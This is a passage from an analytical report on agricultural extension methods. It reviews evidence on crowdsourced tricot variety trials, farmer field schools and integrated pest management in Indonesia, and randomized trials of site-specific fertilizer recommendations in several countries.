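| Rankings, location, season, planting date and soil | 0.19 | 0.47 | 0.07 |
| Rankings and the season's climate | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.09 |

Adding climate data improved the predictions in all three countries, and adding location as well did not improve them further. The large differences between countries are probably due to the varieties tested. Ethiopian farmers compared very different wheats, many of them traditional, while Indian farmers compared a few carefully selected modern ones that performed similarly.

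In Nicaragua, the tree divided the bean data at a night temperature of 18.7 °C. Above that temperature, three varieties that breeders already knew to be heat-tolerant did better than the farmers' own beans. In Ethiopia, the important variable was cold at night. The traditional wheats that did well in the cold came from higher places (2,483 metres above sea level on average) than the cold-sensitive ones (2,101 metres). The farmers had not known what the researchers would look for, so these patterns are good evidence that their rankings reflected how the plants grew.

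The benefit to a farmer is smaller than the table suggests, because she has to choose her seed before she knows the season's weather. When van Etten and colleagues predicted results in other seasons, the score for Nicaragua was 0.153 without climate data, 0.154 with the area's usual climate, and 0.175 with the season's actual weather. Ethiopia showed the same pattern. In India, the usual climate helped a little more, but most of the improvement still depended on the actual weather. Better seasonal forecasts would therefore make the rankings more useful.

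Even so, the results differed from the official advice.

| Crop | Earlier recommendation | What the trials favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Beans, Nicaragua | INTA Rojo and INTA Matagalpa | INTA Fuerte Sequía and INTA Centro Sur, which the national catalogue recommends only for warm areas elsewhere |
| Durum wheat, Ethiopia | The same three modern varieties for all the highlands | Different varieties in different areas, including some traditional ones |
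| Bread wheat, India | HD 2967, released in 2011 | K 9107, released in 1996, and in some areas HD 2733 |

The areas that suited each variety did not follow the administrative boundaries or agricultural zones that governments usually use for recommendations.

Van Etten and colleagues estimated how often the newly favoured variety would beat the best of those recommended before. It would do so 58 to 60 percent of the time in Nicaragua, 59 to 65 percent in Ethiopia and 51 to 62 percent in India. A figure of 50 percent would mean no improvement. They consider these benefits substantial over large areas, but for one farmer in one season, the older recommendation would still often do better. The percentages come from the same models as the recommendations, and nobody had yet checked them by having some farmers follow the new advice.

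In Nicaragua, the farmers' own beans deserve more attention than they get in such comparisons. Averaged over all the farms and 15 years of weather, their worth was 0.130, compared with 0.125 for INTA Fuerte Sequía and 0.088 for INTA Rojo, the officially recommended variety. By the two-variety formula, INTA Fuerte Sequía would beat INTA Rojo about 59 percent of the time, but the local beans only about 49 percent of the time. It has a clear advantage over the local beans where nights are warm, but farmers with cool nights had little reason to change their seed.

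A cautious farmer might also want to know how badly a variety can do. In Ethiopia, the traditional wheat 208279 was the most likely to come first overall, but under unfavourable conditions it trailed the best alternative by much more than the modern variety Hitosa did. In all three countries, the safest variety was not the one most likely to come first.

Rankings cannot show how much more a farmer would harvest. A variety that wins by a handful of grain ranks the same as one that doubles the yield, so rankings alone are not enough to work out whether more expensive seed is worth buying or how much progress breeders have made. One remedy is to ask tricot farmers for their yields as well as their rankings. *Accuracy of farmer-generated yield estimations of common bean in decentralised on-farm trials*, a more recent study in sub-Saharan Africa, checks farmers' figures against technicians' measurements.

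### Who takes part and who decides

Critics of participatory research have long worried that local elites will capture it. Chambers and Ghildyal raised this complaint about farming systems methods, which they otherwise admired, noting that few if any had deliberately looked for the poorest farmers. In Malawi, Snapp noticed that men and the relatives of chiefs or extension staff had the best access to the mother trials, even though the project had set out to include everyone. The baby trials seemed open to all. Spreading small trials over many farms therefore appears to limit elite capture, probably because there is less for anyone to monopolise.

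Tricot goes further in this direction, but the farmers are still volunteers. Assigning packages of varieties at random makes the comparison fair, since no variety goes only to the best farmers. But it does not ensure that the farmers are typical of their district, which the Kenyan soybean trials achieved by selecting farmers at random. Having many women among the participants also does not guarantee that their preferences will count. In Malawi, 132 of the 197 farmers who recently assessed new beans were women, according to the Alliance of Bioversity International and CIAT's *Farmers take lead in shaping Malawi's next generation of bean varieties*. If women had cared most about cooking time and men about price, a single pooled ranking could have hidden the disagreement. Van Etten and colleagues suggest adding social and economic data to the climate data, which would help reveal such differences.

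Another complaint is that scientists consult farmers only for show. Biggs had found that scientists consulted farmers much more often than they shared decisions with them. The difference mattered in a fertilizer project in Colombia, described by Chambers and Ghildyal, in which a researcher named Ashby compared trials that scientists ran alone, trials that scientists designed and farmers carried out, and trials that both designed. When farmers carried out the scientists' design, some waited for instructions and others "ruined" the experiment from the scientists' point of view. For the shared trials, the scientists began by asking farmers to teach them how to plant and fertilize beans. The agronomist was clumsy with the farmers' tools and kept arguing with the farmers who were teaching him.

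By this standard tricot involves little participation, because scientists choose the varieties and the question, and farmers only rank the varieties they are sent. Their rankings can still overturn official advice, as they did in Nicaragua. But farmers who want to set the questions themselves need a more permanent arrangement. *Synergies at the interface of farmer–scientist partnerships* (Humphries, Rosas and colleagues) describes local research committees in Honduras, where farmers have worked with plant breeders and charities for 22 years.

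### Cost and the number of farmers

Participation takes a lot of staff time. Snapp and colleagues surveyed 39 researchers and extension workers who had taken part in the Malawian trials and a related project. More than 90 percent agreed that involving farmers tends to improve adoption, but 63 percent were worried about the cost and the time. The related project, in which scientists and villagers mapped their land and set priorities together before testing anything, took a year longer than the mother and baby trials. But it shifted the scientists' focus from soil conservation, which they had planned to study, to food and soil fertility, which mattered more to the villagers.

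Participatory breeding costs money, but Mustafa, Ceccarelli and Grando (2006) argue in *Benefit-cost analysis of participatory breeding program in Syria* that farmers adopt varieties sooner, and are more likely to adopt them at all, when they have helped to choose them. A conventional programme also wastes money if it spends ten years on a variety that no farmer plants. Tricot costs less per farmer because it needs only three contacts, to hand out the seed, collect the ranking and return the results. In the trials that van Etten and colleagues analysed, field agents still visited farmers to collect the rankings, although a phone call would be enough.

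Small numbers are a more serious weakness of the older studies. Kalinga III did best in the village of Sadera, where it yielded 84 percent more than the local rice, but only five farmers there had compared the two, so the result could easily be chance. Researchers can pool villages to get a more reliable average, but this hides the differences that participation was supposed to reveal. Tricot reduces this problem but does not remove it. The Nicaraguan data covered ten named varieties plus the farmers' own, and splitting them by temperature left 501 records in the cool group and 341 in the warm one. Splitting these groups again by wealth or sex would have left very few records for each variety.

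### How far to trust farmers' judgements

A farmer may praise a variety out of politeness or misjudge it by eye. In 1993 farmers in Rajasthan were less sure than those elsewhere that Kalinga III yielded more than their own rice. When the project measured harvests the following year, however, the variety's yield advantage was largest in the two Rajasthan villages. The farmers may still have been right about 1993, which was dry, whereas 1994 was very wet. Joshi and Witcombe's best answer to doubts about farmers' opinions was to charge for the seed, because a farmer who buys it risks money on the variety.

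Because the project supplied the seed for its legume trials in Malawi, a farmer could rate groundnut highly and still be unable to plant it the next year. Of the 44 baby trials that Snapp, Rohrbach and colleagues began, 33 gave usable results, and farmers rated the legumes far above maize alone. Rainfall in both years was somewhat better than average, and the researchers doubted that farmers would adopt the new system widely. They surveyed 329 households in the trial villages and others nearby to find out why they grew so few legumes. In every area, a lack of seed or of cash to buy it made up about half or more of the reasons farmers gave. Many households also wanted to be sure of enough maize before they gave land to anything else.

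## Farmer field schools and the teaching of judgement

Farmers who help researchers find a better variety can plant it for years, but advice on pests goes out of date much faster, because a field that needs no treatment this week may need it the next. Farmer field schools therefore teach farmers to judge the crop for themselves. *Farmer Field Schools for Improving Farming Practices and Farmer Outcomes* (Waddington, Snilstveit and colleagues, 2014) reports that at least 10 million farmers in 90 countries have attended one. The schools began in Indonesia, where official advice to spray rice on fixed dates had gone badly wrong.

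### How spraying made the pest worse

In the 1970s and early 1980s the Indonesian government raised rice yields with a package of new varieties, fertilizer, irrigation and insecticide. Farmers who bought seed on credit had to take the whole package and were told to spray on a fixed schedule, whether or not they had seen pests. By the mid-1980s the government was spending more than $150 million a year on pesticide subsidies (Thorburn 2015, *The Rise and Demise of Integrated Pest Management in Rice in Indonesia*).

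The brown planthopper is an insect about three millimetres long that sucks sap from rice. In the 1960s it was so unimportant that the two main books on Asian rice pests did not include a picture of it. Spiders ate the planthoppers, and a small bug ate their eggs. Insecticide killed these predators, but many planthopper eggs survived inside the leaves. A female lays 200 to 400 eggs and the life cycle takes only 22 days, so the pest soon came back in greater numbers. Breeders released resistant varieties, but within a few seasons new types of planthopper could feed on them. In 1985 and 1986 planthoppers destroyed an estimated 275,000 hectares of rice.

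The government was slow to find out, because officials at each level played down the damage in reports to their superiors. President Suharto learned how bad it was only after farmers from his home village appealed to his brother. In October 1986 scientists brought matchboxes of insects and spiders to his office to explain the problem. He banned 57 pesticide formulations, began to phase out the subsidies and made *integrated pest management* national policy. Under this approach, farmers rely mainly on healthy plants and the pests' natural enemies, and use pesticide only against a specific pest that threatens serious damage.

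The government first tried to teach the new approach through Training and Visit, after giving the agents a six-day course. The money, about $4.2 million, ran out in seven months, when the agents had reached fewer than a tenth of the 10,300 farmers they were supposed to train. Fewer than a quarter of those farmers entered a rice field during the training. In 1989 the national planning agency started again with field schools and technical help from the FAO. The agency kept the pilot out of the agriculture ministry, which was committed to the old methods and had close ties to pesticide companies.

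### A season at a field school

About 25 farmers meet for half a day each week over roughly twelve weeks. They often compare two plots of rice, one sprayed according to the ministry's guidelines and the other managed as the group decides.

Each meeting starts in the field, where the farmers walk diagonally across each plot in groups of five, stopping at randomly chosen plants. They count the pests and predators, look for damage, weeds and disease, and note the weather, the water and how far the rice has grown. Then they sit down in a nearby house or shed and draw what they found on large sheets of paper. The groups discuss their drawings and decide whether the crop needs anything.

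The facilitator tries not to answer questions directly. If nobody knows whether an insect eats rice or other insects, the farmers can put netting over a rice plant, shut the insect inside and watch. They fill a sprayer with dye instead of insecticide to learn how much lands on their skin.

The textbook rule for spraying is the *economic threshold*, which is to treat a pest only if the crop it would destroy is worth more than the treatment. If planthoppers would destroy 100 kilograms of rice at 20 cents a kilogram and spraying costs $15, the farmer should spray. But she has to estimate that loss, which depends on how many spiders are in the field and how old the rice is. Indonesian farmers found the calculation confusing, so the programme's staff dropped it and encouraged farmers to rely on what they had seen in their own fields.

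### What farmers learned

A graduate should be able to tell a pest from a predator, predict what spraying will do to both, and set up a small experiment when unsure. Farmers in Indramayu, in West Java, did all of this during an outbreak of white stemborers, moths whose larvae bore into rice stems. In 1990 the ministry wanted to spray the area from the air, but the programme's staff persuaded it to wait, and villagers and schoolchildren collected the moths' eggs by hand.

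This worked but took a lot of time, so farmers looked for an easier method. They found that sprayed moths still laid eggs before dying, and that sprayed eggs still hatched. Using light traps, and rain gauges made from water bottles, they worked out that most moths emerged after the first heavy rain of the season. The moths cannot feed, and they die within a week or so. The farmers therefore organised the surrounding villages to plant their seedbeds only after the main flight, so that the moths would have no young rice to lay eggs on. Stemborer incidence fell below 5 percent, compared with 25 percent in neighbouring areas.

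A programme coordinator had helped them design the trapping study and explained how the insects lie dormant, so the study shows what graduates can do with an expert's help. The average graduate learned less. Waddington and colleagues found three reasonably sound studies that tested farmers' knowledge, and participants scored 0.21 standard deviations higher than other farmers, enough to move a farmer from the middle of the group to about the 58th percentile. None of these studies measured whether farmers had become better at solving problems, the main skill the schools are supposed to teach.

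### Effects on the farmers who attended

Farmers in the Indonesian pilot cut their spraying from an average of 2.8 times a season to less than once, and had slightly higher yields than other farmers. But the government had just banned many insecticides and was withdrawing the subsidies, so farmers who never attended a school were probably spraying less too.

In *Sending Farmers Back to School*, Feder, Murgai and Quizon (2003) used 1991 and 1999 surveys of 320 Javanese households. None of the households' villages had a field school in 1991. By 1999 all but five had one, and the 52 households in those five villages served as controls.

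| | Controls | Neighbours of graduates | Graduates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Households | 52 | 156 | 112 |
| Land owned in 1991, hectares | 0.61 | 0.71 | 1.24 |
| Change in rice yield | −15% | −7% | −11% |
| Change in pesticide spending per hectare, after inflation | +169% | +118% | +81% |

The graduates did better than the controls on yields and pesticide use, but differences of this size could easily be due to chance. When Feder and colleagues allowed for differences between households, villages and districts, they found no significant benefit on either measure. They also found that, before attending, the graduates had been increasing their yields faster than other farmers and their pesticide use more slowly. Officials and group leaders had chosen the participants and tended to pick capable farmers.

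This may explain a puzzle that *Does sending farmers back to school have an impact?* describes. Most case studies report large benefits, but studies that followed the same Indonesian households over time could not confirm them. But Feder and colleagues had only five control villages, so bad luck in one or two could have changed the result, and a modest benefit remains possible.

The increase in pesticide spending is hard to reconcile with Thorburn's account that Indonesian farmers misused pesticides far less by 1999. Both could be right if farmers had switched to more expensive products that spare the predators, since the surveys recorded how much farmers spent, not what they sprayed.

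Waddington and colleagues collected 92 evaluations from around the world and judged only 15 sound enough to guide policy. None was a randomized trial. The table shows their averages, with 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets. The figures for neighbours cover only schools that taught integrated pest management.

| Outcome | Participants | Neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Yield | +13% (4 to 22) | +2% (−3 to 8) |
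| Pesticide use | −23% (−39 to −3) | −5% (−36 to 39) |
| Revenue (after costs, for participants) | +19% (11 to 27) | +9% (3 to 15) |

The results for participants are encouraging but uncertain. A summary table in the same review shows a 17 percent fall in pesticide use, with a confidence interval that includes zero. Researchers also seem to have left some small studies with disappointing yields unpublished. The weaker evaluations reported a yield gain of 26 percent, twice that of the better ones. Nearly all the good results came from pilot programmes and were measured within two years of the training. The review found no lasting benefit from national programmes, though researchers had evaluated only two.

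The first randomized trials came later. In *Assessing the impact of farmer field schools on fertiliser use in China*, Burger, Fu and colleagues (2015) randomly assigned 56 rice-growing villages and 36 tomato-growing villages to have a school or not. Average fertilizer use did not change significantly for either crop. But rice farmers who had been using the least nitrogen increased their use more than similar farmers in villages without a school, and participants overall moved closer to the recommended amount. Tomato growers showed no clear benefit.

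The average hid the improvement in rice because some farmers needed to use more fertilizer and others less. Still, the recommended amount is an odd standard for a course in judgement, because a farmer who correctly worked out that her field needed a different amount would have counted as a failure.

### Why neighbours learned so little

By 1999 more than a million Indonesian farmers had attended a field school, but that was only about 2 percent of the country's rice farmers and farm workers. The planners had expected graduates to teach the others.

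The review found no sign that neighbours generally learned more, sprayed less or harvested more. Their revenue was 9 percent higher in two studies, which is hard to explain if their yields and spraying stayed the same. Where schools picked better-educated cotton growers, neighbours cut their pesticide use, but the effect faded.

A field school graduate can easily tell a neighbour not to spray in the first 30 days after planting, but she cannot pass on twelve weeks of practice in a conversation. In Cameroon and Kenya, simple techniques such as pruning and weeding spread more readily than the principles behind them.

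Untrained neighbours can also make it harder for graduates to use what they learned. Feder and colleagues suggest that pests from neighbours' fields may re-infest a graduate's crop and lead her to start spraying again. In one Indonesian study cited by Waddington and colleagues, neighbours' disbelief was the main thing that discouraged graduates.

### Is it worth the cost?

Feder and colleagues put the cost of training a farmer at about $49, which they consider conservative. In their second survey, graduates were spending around 202,000 rupiah a hectare on pesticide, or roughly $20 at the exchange rate of the time. A 23 percent cut would save less than $5 a season, so a farmer with one hectare would need more than ten seasons to recover the cost of training. A 13 percent rise in yield would give her about 700 kilograms more rice, which would repay the cost in a single season even at 10 cents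 a kilogram. The economic case therefore depends mostly on yields, but Feder and colleagues found no gain in yields, and the review suspected that researchers had not published some of the poor results.

Defenders reply that yields and spending are too narrow a measure, because field schools are also supposed to improve farmers' health, confidence and ability to organise. Feder and colleagues measured none of these benefits, and hardly anyone else has measured them well. The review found one reasonably sound study of confidence, from Peru, and no valid estimates of effects on health. In the Peruvian study, participants were about twice as likely as other farmers to report, for example, feeling able to solve problems in the field. Feder and colleagues doubt that health or the environment improved much in Indonesia, because they found no effect on pesticide use.

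Defenders also blame the way the Indonesian programme expanded. The pilot had trained pest observers for 15 months to run the schools. After the agriculture ministry took over, money arrived late, so some training no longer matched the growing season. Many farmers missed sessions, officials went back to giving instructions, and some schools existed only on paper. Feder and colleagues may well have evaluated many bad schools. But a government that wants to train millions of farmers has to work with the facilitators it can find, and extension agents who have spent years giving instructions may struggle to stop. Waddington and colleagues think field schools are better suited to gradual expansion, with thorough coverage of each community, than to a quick national programme.

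The national programme ended in 1999, and the government then loosened its controls on pesticides. Pesticide imports rose from $50 million in 2000 to almost $300 million in 2012. Pesticide companies offered farmers prizes and ran one-day "field schools" of their own. On Java, the area infested by planthoppers grew from about 24,000 hectares in 2008 to 224,000 in 2011. Thorburn blames heavy spraying and the government's promotion of vulnerable hybrid rice, although two very wet years probably made the outbreak worse. Because so few farmers had attended the original schools, the outbreak is weak evidence about whether graduates kept their skills.

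### When to teach a method and when to give an answer

Suppose a pest becomes serious in one season out of five. Spraying costs $15, and a serious attack costs $60 if the farmer does nothing. Over five seasons, a farmer who always sprays spends $75 and one who never sprays loses $60, so the better fixed advice is never to spray. A farmer who can recognise a serious attack in time spends only $15. Compared with never spraying, her skill saves an average of $9 a season, which repays a $49 course in five or six seasons, without counting her time. If she misses half of the attacks, repaying the course takes about eleven seasons.

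Teaching is worthwhile here because the right decision keeps changing. *The Farmer Field School*, a paper on malaria control, points out that insect numbers can vary manyfold between places and over time. If the pest were serious every season, a standing instruction to spray would work just as well. A user who brings an AI assistant the same kind of problem every week may likewise gain from learning how to solve it, while someone with a one-off question usually needs only the answer.

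The farmer must also be able to see what matters. She can count spiders, but she will learn more about the phosphorus in her soil from a soil test than from a season of careful observation. And she must be able to recover from the mistakes she makes while learning. Losing part of one crop may be tolerable, but nobody should learn by trial and error how to handle a poisonous insecticide. Feder and colleagues suggest sharing safety rules for chemicals through the mass media, and simplifying the rest of the course so that it costs less and spreads more easily.

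Clear instructions may be enough for a new seed or technique. J-PAL's *Improving agricultural information and extension services to increase small-scale farmer productivity* cites eight studies in which telling farmers about the benefits and proper use of a new practice increased their knowledge, their adoption of it and, in some cases, their yields.

Farmers can also use a method to find an answer that others can follow. The farmers in Indramayu needed a series of experiments to discover when the moths flew, but the surrounding villages only had to know when to plant their seedbeds. Leaving each farmer to judge for herself would have worked less well, because the villages had to plant at about the same time. Any early seedbed would have given the moths somewhere to lay their eggs.

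## Whether tailored recommendations outperform general ones

A farmer cannot judge the nutrients in her soil by eye, but an adviser can collect facts about the field and calculate a dose of fertilizer for it. Over the past decade, economists have tested these tailored recommendations in randomized trials, mostly on maize and rice. Farmers who received them often harvested more than farmers who did not. But the tailored dose usually came with general tips, extra visits or money, which may account for much of the gain.

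### How an adviser works out a dose for one field

The most direct way to tailor fertilizer advice is to test the soil. *Autonomy and Specificity in Agricultural Technology Adoption* (Corral, Giné and colleagues, 2020) reports a trial in the Mexican state of Tlaxcala in which a laboratory measured the nutrients, acidity and texture of soil from each farmer's maize plot. Assuming that a harvest of a given size needs a certain quantity of each nutrient, the laboratory worked out what the soil lacked and chose the cheapest mix of fertilizers to supply it.

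Soil varies within a field, so a few samples can misrepresent it, and laboratory analysis adds more errors. *Soil tests, vouchers, and the limits of site-specific fertilizer recommendations* (Assefa, Atkinson and colleagues, 2026) cites an argument by Schut and Giller that these errors leave too little reliable information to advise on a single field. Tests also cost more than many farmers will pay, and only 15 percent of the farmers in the Mexican trial had ever bought one.

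A cheaper way to tailor advice is to ask the farmer. AfricaRice's *RiceAdvice* describes a phone app of the same name that an extension agent uses to ask a rice farmer about 20 questions. They cover her location, water supply, rice variety, usual yield and past practices, and the local prices of fertilizer and rice. A similar tool for maize, Nutrient Expert, also asks about the colour and texture of the soil. It feeds the answers into a crop model, a set of equations that predicts yield from the available nutrients. Researchers fitted this model to trials in which they left out one nutrient at a time and measured how much the yield fell.

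This method needs no laboratory, but it relies on the farmer's memory of past harvests and a guess at the price she will get for the next one. It may also fail to account for the weather. The version of Nutrient Expert that researchers tested in Nigeria could not use local rainfall records, and AfricaRice recommends its app only for land with a good water supply, because the effect of nitrogen depends heavily on soil moisture.

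An adviser can also use a map to tailor recommendations. *Next-Generation decision support tool for data-driven fertilizer recommendations to enhance maize performance* presents a tool for Ethiopia that applies machine learning to past fertilizer trials, soil data and other geographic data to predict the best dose for each 250-metre square. Once the map exists, looking up another farm takes almost no extra work. But each square covers 6.25 hectares, enough for seven or eight typical Nigerian maize plots, and the map cannot show which of those farmers spread manure last year.

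### What happened to yields and profits

Two of the main trials took place in northern Nigeria. *One size fits all* (Arouna, Michler and colleagues, 2020) tested RiceAdvice, and *Digital extension, price risk, and farm performance* (Oyinbo, Chamberlin and colleagues, 2021) tested Nutrient Expert. In Ethiopia, *Site-specific agronomic information and technology adoption* (Ayalew, Chamberlin and Newman, 2022) tested advice to maize farmers on the fertilizer blend and dose for their own plot, timing, and the yield to expect. The table compares these results with those from Mexico and Malawi.

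| Trial | Households | Comparison group | What the others received | Yield | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rice, Nigeria | 700 | General advice from an agent | Tailored advice | +7% | +10% |
| | | | Tailored advice and free fertilizer | +20% | +23% |
| Maize, Nigeria, after two years | 792 | General dose only | Tailored advice | +9% | No clear change |
| | | | Tailored advice and past maize prices | +19% | +14% |
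| Maize, Ethiopia | 738 | No new advice | Tailored advice | about +15% | Higher |
| Maize, Mexico | 678 | No new advice | Soil-test advice for the area, with training | No clear change | No clear change |
| Maize, Malawi | 2,034 | No new advice | Soil-test advice for the plot | No change | No change |

The rice trial is the fairest comparison of tailored with general advice, because agents visited both groups two to four times a season. Farmers with tailored advice used about as much fertilizer on average as the others, but some used more than before and some less. They also changed the balance between types of fertilizer and applied one type earlier. Their profit was about $120 a hectare higher, or $104 on the average rice farm. That would easily cover the cost of an agent's time to ask 20 questions on a visit he was already making. But most farmers never see an agent, and the extra profit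 might not cover the cost of several new visits.

AfricaRice estimates that if all 124,000 rice farmers in Kano State used the app, they would gain $59 million. Advice alone, at $104 per farmer, would bring them about $13 million a season. The $59 million is roughly what they would gain from two seasons of advice with free fertilizer, and the evidence for that combination comes from only five villages.

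In Ethiopia, tailored advice brought the nutrients farmers applied about 19 kilograms a hectare closer to the recommended amount. Giving one group free crop insurance as well made no further difference. Ayalew and colleagues subtracted only the cost of fertilizer when they calculated profit, so the true gain in profit was smaller if farmers also worked longer or hired help. They found no increase in what households consumed.

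Projects that report larger gains have often measured them less carefully. Desta, Mesfin and colleagues, in *NextGen agroadvisory boosts Ethiopian wheat yields by 38%*, describe a pilot that reached over 50,000 farmers, of whom 16.6 percent adopted the advice. Farmers who adopt advice may differ from those who ignore it. If adopters did gain 38 percent and the others gained nothing, the average gain among all the farmers reached would be only about 6 percent. *An ex ante evaluation of targeted fertilizer recommendations for Ethiopian cereal producers*, which covered sorghum, teff and wheat, reports in preliminary findings that varying the dose by position on the slope seemed only marginally more profitable than the existing recommendation.

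### The general advice inside the tailored package

The Nigerian maize trial shows how hard it is to tell what tailoring contributed. Nutrient Expert calculated a separate dose for each plot, but its average dose was almost the same as the official recommendation.

| Kilograms per hectare | General recommendation | Average tailored recommendation | What farmers were using |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen | 120 | 129 | 58 |
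| Phosphate | 60 | 57 | 17 |
| Potash | 60 | 56 | 17 |

The tool recommended different doses for different plots, but about 95 percent of farmers were using less than it recommended for their own plot, so nearly all of them got the same basic message, to use more fertilizer. Those who received only the tailored advice did not use significantly more, even after two years.

Farmers did change how they applied fertilizer. The tool also advised them to apply some at sowing, split the nitrogen into several applications and place it beside each plant. This advice was the same for every farmer who received it, and the comparison group did not receive it. The share of farmers who fertilized at sowing rose by 15 to 18 percentage points, from 14 percent. Oyinbo and colleagues describe this as an absolute increase of around 2 percent, apparently because they multiplied the two figures. A second paper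 on the trial, *Sustainable maize intensification through site-specific nutrient management advice* (Maertens, Oyinbo and colleagues, 2023), reports increases of up to 116 percent in the use of such practices.

Much of the yield gain may therefore have come from general advice. Oyinbo and colleagues acknowledge that a separate group given only the general tips would have helped settle this.

The other addition to the package was also largely general. One group of farmers learned how much maize prices in the region had varied after harvest over the previous nine years, and what they could expect to earn from fertilizer at a low, middling and high price. After two years, their yields had risen about twice as much as those of farmers who got only the tailored advice. They were using about 15 percent more nutrients, and their net revenue was $69 a hectare higher. The price history may have made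 the investment seem less risky. *AI Advisory, Risk Communication, and Investment under Uncertainty* (Chamberlin, Gebrekidan and Oyinbo, 2026) describes a registered trial in 240 Nigerian villages that will test AI-based advice with and without such information about risk.

General messages can also have an effect on their own. *Digital Information Provision and Behavior Change* (Fabregas, Kremer and colleagues, 2024) pooled six experiments in Kenya and Rwanda that sent farmers text messages recommending inputs. The messages raised the odds that a farmer followed the recommendation by about 22 percent. If 10 farmers in 100 would have bought the input anyway, about 12 would buy it after receiving the messages. More detailed information did not significantly increase the effect. The effect is small, but text messages are cheap enough that sending them can still be worthwhile.

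### Advice for the plot or for the area

In Mexico, Corral and colleagues tested whether recommendations work better when they are tailored to a farmer's own plot. They grouped farmers into 26 local areas and tested everyone's soil. Some farmers received a recommendation for their own plot, while others received one based on the average of all the tests in their area. Both groups attended the same training sessions, had visits from the same extension firm, and received a grant of 2,000 pesos (about $150) that they could spend only on the recommended inputs.

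Differences within areas made up about 80 percent of the variation in soil phosphorus and potassium and almost 90 percent of the variation in nitrogen, so if tailoring advice to the plot helps anywhere, it should have helped here. Yet compared with farmers given area advice, farmers given plot-level advice adopted slightly fewer of the recommended practices. They harvested 120 kilograms more maize per hectare, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

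One explanation is that the two recommendations differed much less from each other than from what farmers had been doing. Farmers had been applying 267 kilograms of urea, a nitrogen fertilizer, to each hectare. The plot-level recommendation averaged 151 kilograms and the area recommendation 139. Both also included over three times as much potassium fertilizer as farmers had been using. Most of the correction was therefore the same for everyone, as in Busia, where the ministry could have improved its advice by recommending a smaller dose.

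Measurement error may also have favoured the area average. Some of the variation within areas must come from errors in sampling and testing, which carry over into plot-level recommendations. Random errors largely cancel out in the average of 20 or so tests.

An average can also hide a real shortage. Suppose one farmer's soil lacks 20 kilograms of phosphorus and her neighbour's has 20 kilograms more than it needs. With plot-level advice, she adds 20 kilograms and her neighbour adds none. The area average shows no shortage, so with area advice neither adds any, and her maize lacks phosphorus. For the same reason, the area recommendations included less fertilizer overall. Fewer farmers with plot-level advice bought the second batch of fertilizer, possibly because they had to pay about 700 pesos of their own money for it, compared with 400 for those with area advice.

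Corral and colleagues go a little too far in concluding that a service loses nothing by choosing the cheaper area advice. The extra 120 kilograms is 5 percent of the comparison group's yield, and the trial was too small to rule out a real gain of that size. The trial also took place during a drought, which could have hidden some of the benefit of a better fertilizer mix.

### Freedom to choose the inputs

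A third group in Mexico received area advice and the same grant, but could spend it on anything the fertilizer dealer sold. A fourth received area advice but no grant. The table shows how much each group gained over the comparison group, which harvested 2,360 kilograms a hectare in 2015 and used 0.42 of the new practices on average in 2017.

| Advice and grant | Extra maize in 2015, kg per hectare | Extra new practices in 2017 |
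|---|---|---|
| Area advice, no grant | 210 | 0.24 |
| Area advice, restricted grant | 280 | 0.33 |
| Plot-level advice, restricted grant | 400 | 0.46 |
| Area advice, free choice | 360 | 0.78 |

In 2015, farmers with a free choice followed the advice about as closely as farmers who would have lost the grant by ignoring it. They were a little less likely to rent the recommended sowing machine and a little more likely to buy the first batch of fertilizer. Two years later, well after the grants had ended, they were using clearly more of the new practices than the farmers whose grant had been restricted.

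They also reported more trust in the organisations that advised them and were more likely to say they remembered the advice on sowing. Perhaps having to choose made them pay closer attention. They later used more hybrid seed, which the project had recommended but the grants had not covered, so they were not just rebuying something they had once got free.

The benefit to farmers is less certain. No group showed a clear rise in profits in 2015 after subtracting the cost of the grant, and the project did not measure yields in 2017. *Appropriate Technology Use and Autonomy*, a revised version of the paper, emphasizes the fertilizer savings more. It reports that farmers used less fertilizer without losing yield, and that this cut greenhouse gas emissions by 14 percent.

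### Soil tests that farmers did not follow

Farmers in Malawi were also free to choose their fertilizer, but did not follow the advice. In the 2024–25 season, Assefa and colleagues gave one group a fertilizer recommendation based on a soil test of a plot they chose. Another group received the same recommendation and a voucher worth about $100 for any fertilizer at the nearest branch of a chain of farm shops.

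The recommendation alone changed none of the outcomes the researchers measured. Farmers with vouchers used about 30 kilograms more fertilizer on the tested plot and harvested more maize. Assefa and colleagues report the gain as roughly a third in one part of the paper and 19 percent in another. But the extra fertilizer was about half urea and half a standard compound, the same mixture that the government's subsidy programme provides. Hardly anyone bought the potassium or acidity-reducing lime recommended on the basis of the soil tests. At local prices, the extra maize was worth less than the voucher, even before counting the cost of the soil test.

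No group received a voucher without a recommendation, so the trial cannot fully separate the effect of the voucher from that of the recommendation. But farmers bought the usual products in the usual proportions, so the soil test probably contributed little. Assefa and colleagues could not tell whether farmers bought the usual products because shops lacked the recommended ones, because farmers distrusted the recommended ones, or because the recommendation was hard to follow.

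Studies in other countries have found similar results. In Bangladesh, Beg, Islam and Rahman found little evidence that plot-specific recommendations changed farmers' use of inputs or their yields. In central Malawi, Nyondo and colleagues (2025) found that advice based on soil tests led more farmers to make compost and plant on time, but did not increase their use of commercial fertilizer. Like the Nigerian maize farmers, the Malawian farmers adopted practices that needed more labor but not those that needed more cash.

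Harou and colleagues had more success in Tanzania. Only 4 percent of farmers who received a voucher alone used ammonium sulphate, which supplies sulphur, compared with 50 percent of those who also received a soil-test recommendation. This shows that farmers will buy an unfamiliar product because of a soil test if they have the money. But 92 percent of the plots lacked sulphur, so a general recommendation to use ammonium sulphate would have suited almost everyone. Testing a sample of fields would have been enough to discover this.

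### When tailoring repays its cost

Tailoring can help only if the best action differs between farmers, the adviser can measure what makes it differ, and farmers can act on the result. A weakness in any one of these can remove the benefit, even if the other two are strong.

In the invented district from earlier, where a quarter of farmers have no cash at planting time, the best uniform advice gives an average gain of 45 and perfectly tailored advice gives 85. The benefit of tailoring shrinks quickly when information about farmers is wrong. Suppose an agent asks each farmer whether she has cash, and one answer in ten is wrong. Some farmers with cash then get the small dose, and some without cash get the ruinous full package, so the average falls to 76.5. If 47 percent of the answers are wrong, tailoring does no better than uniform advice, and above that it does worse.

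Tailoring still adds 31.5 to the average when one answer in ten is wrong. But if only one farmer in five follows the tailored advice and the rest follow the general advice, the gain falls to 6.3. That is still enough to justify asking a question that takes a minute, but it is less than the 10 that a laboratory test costs.

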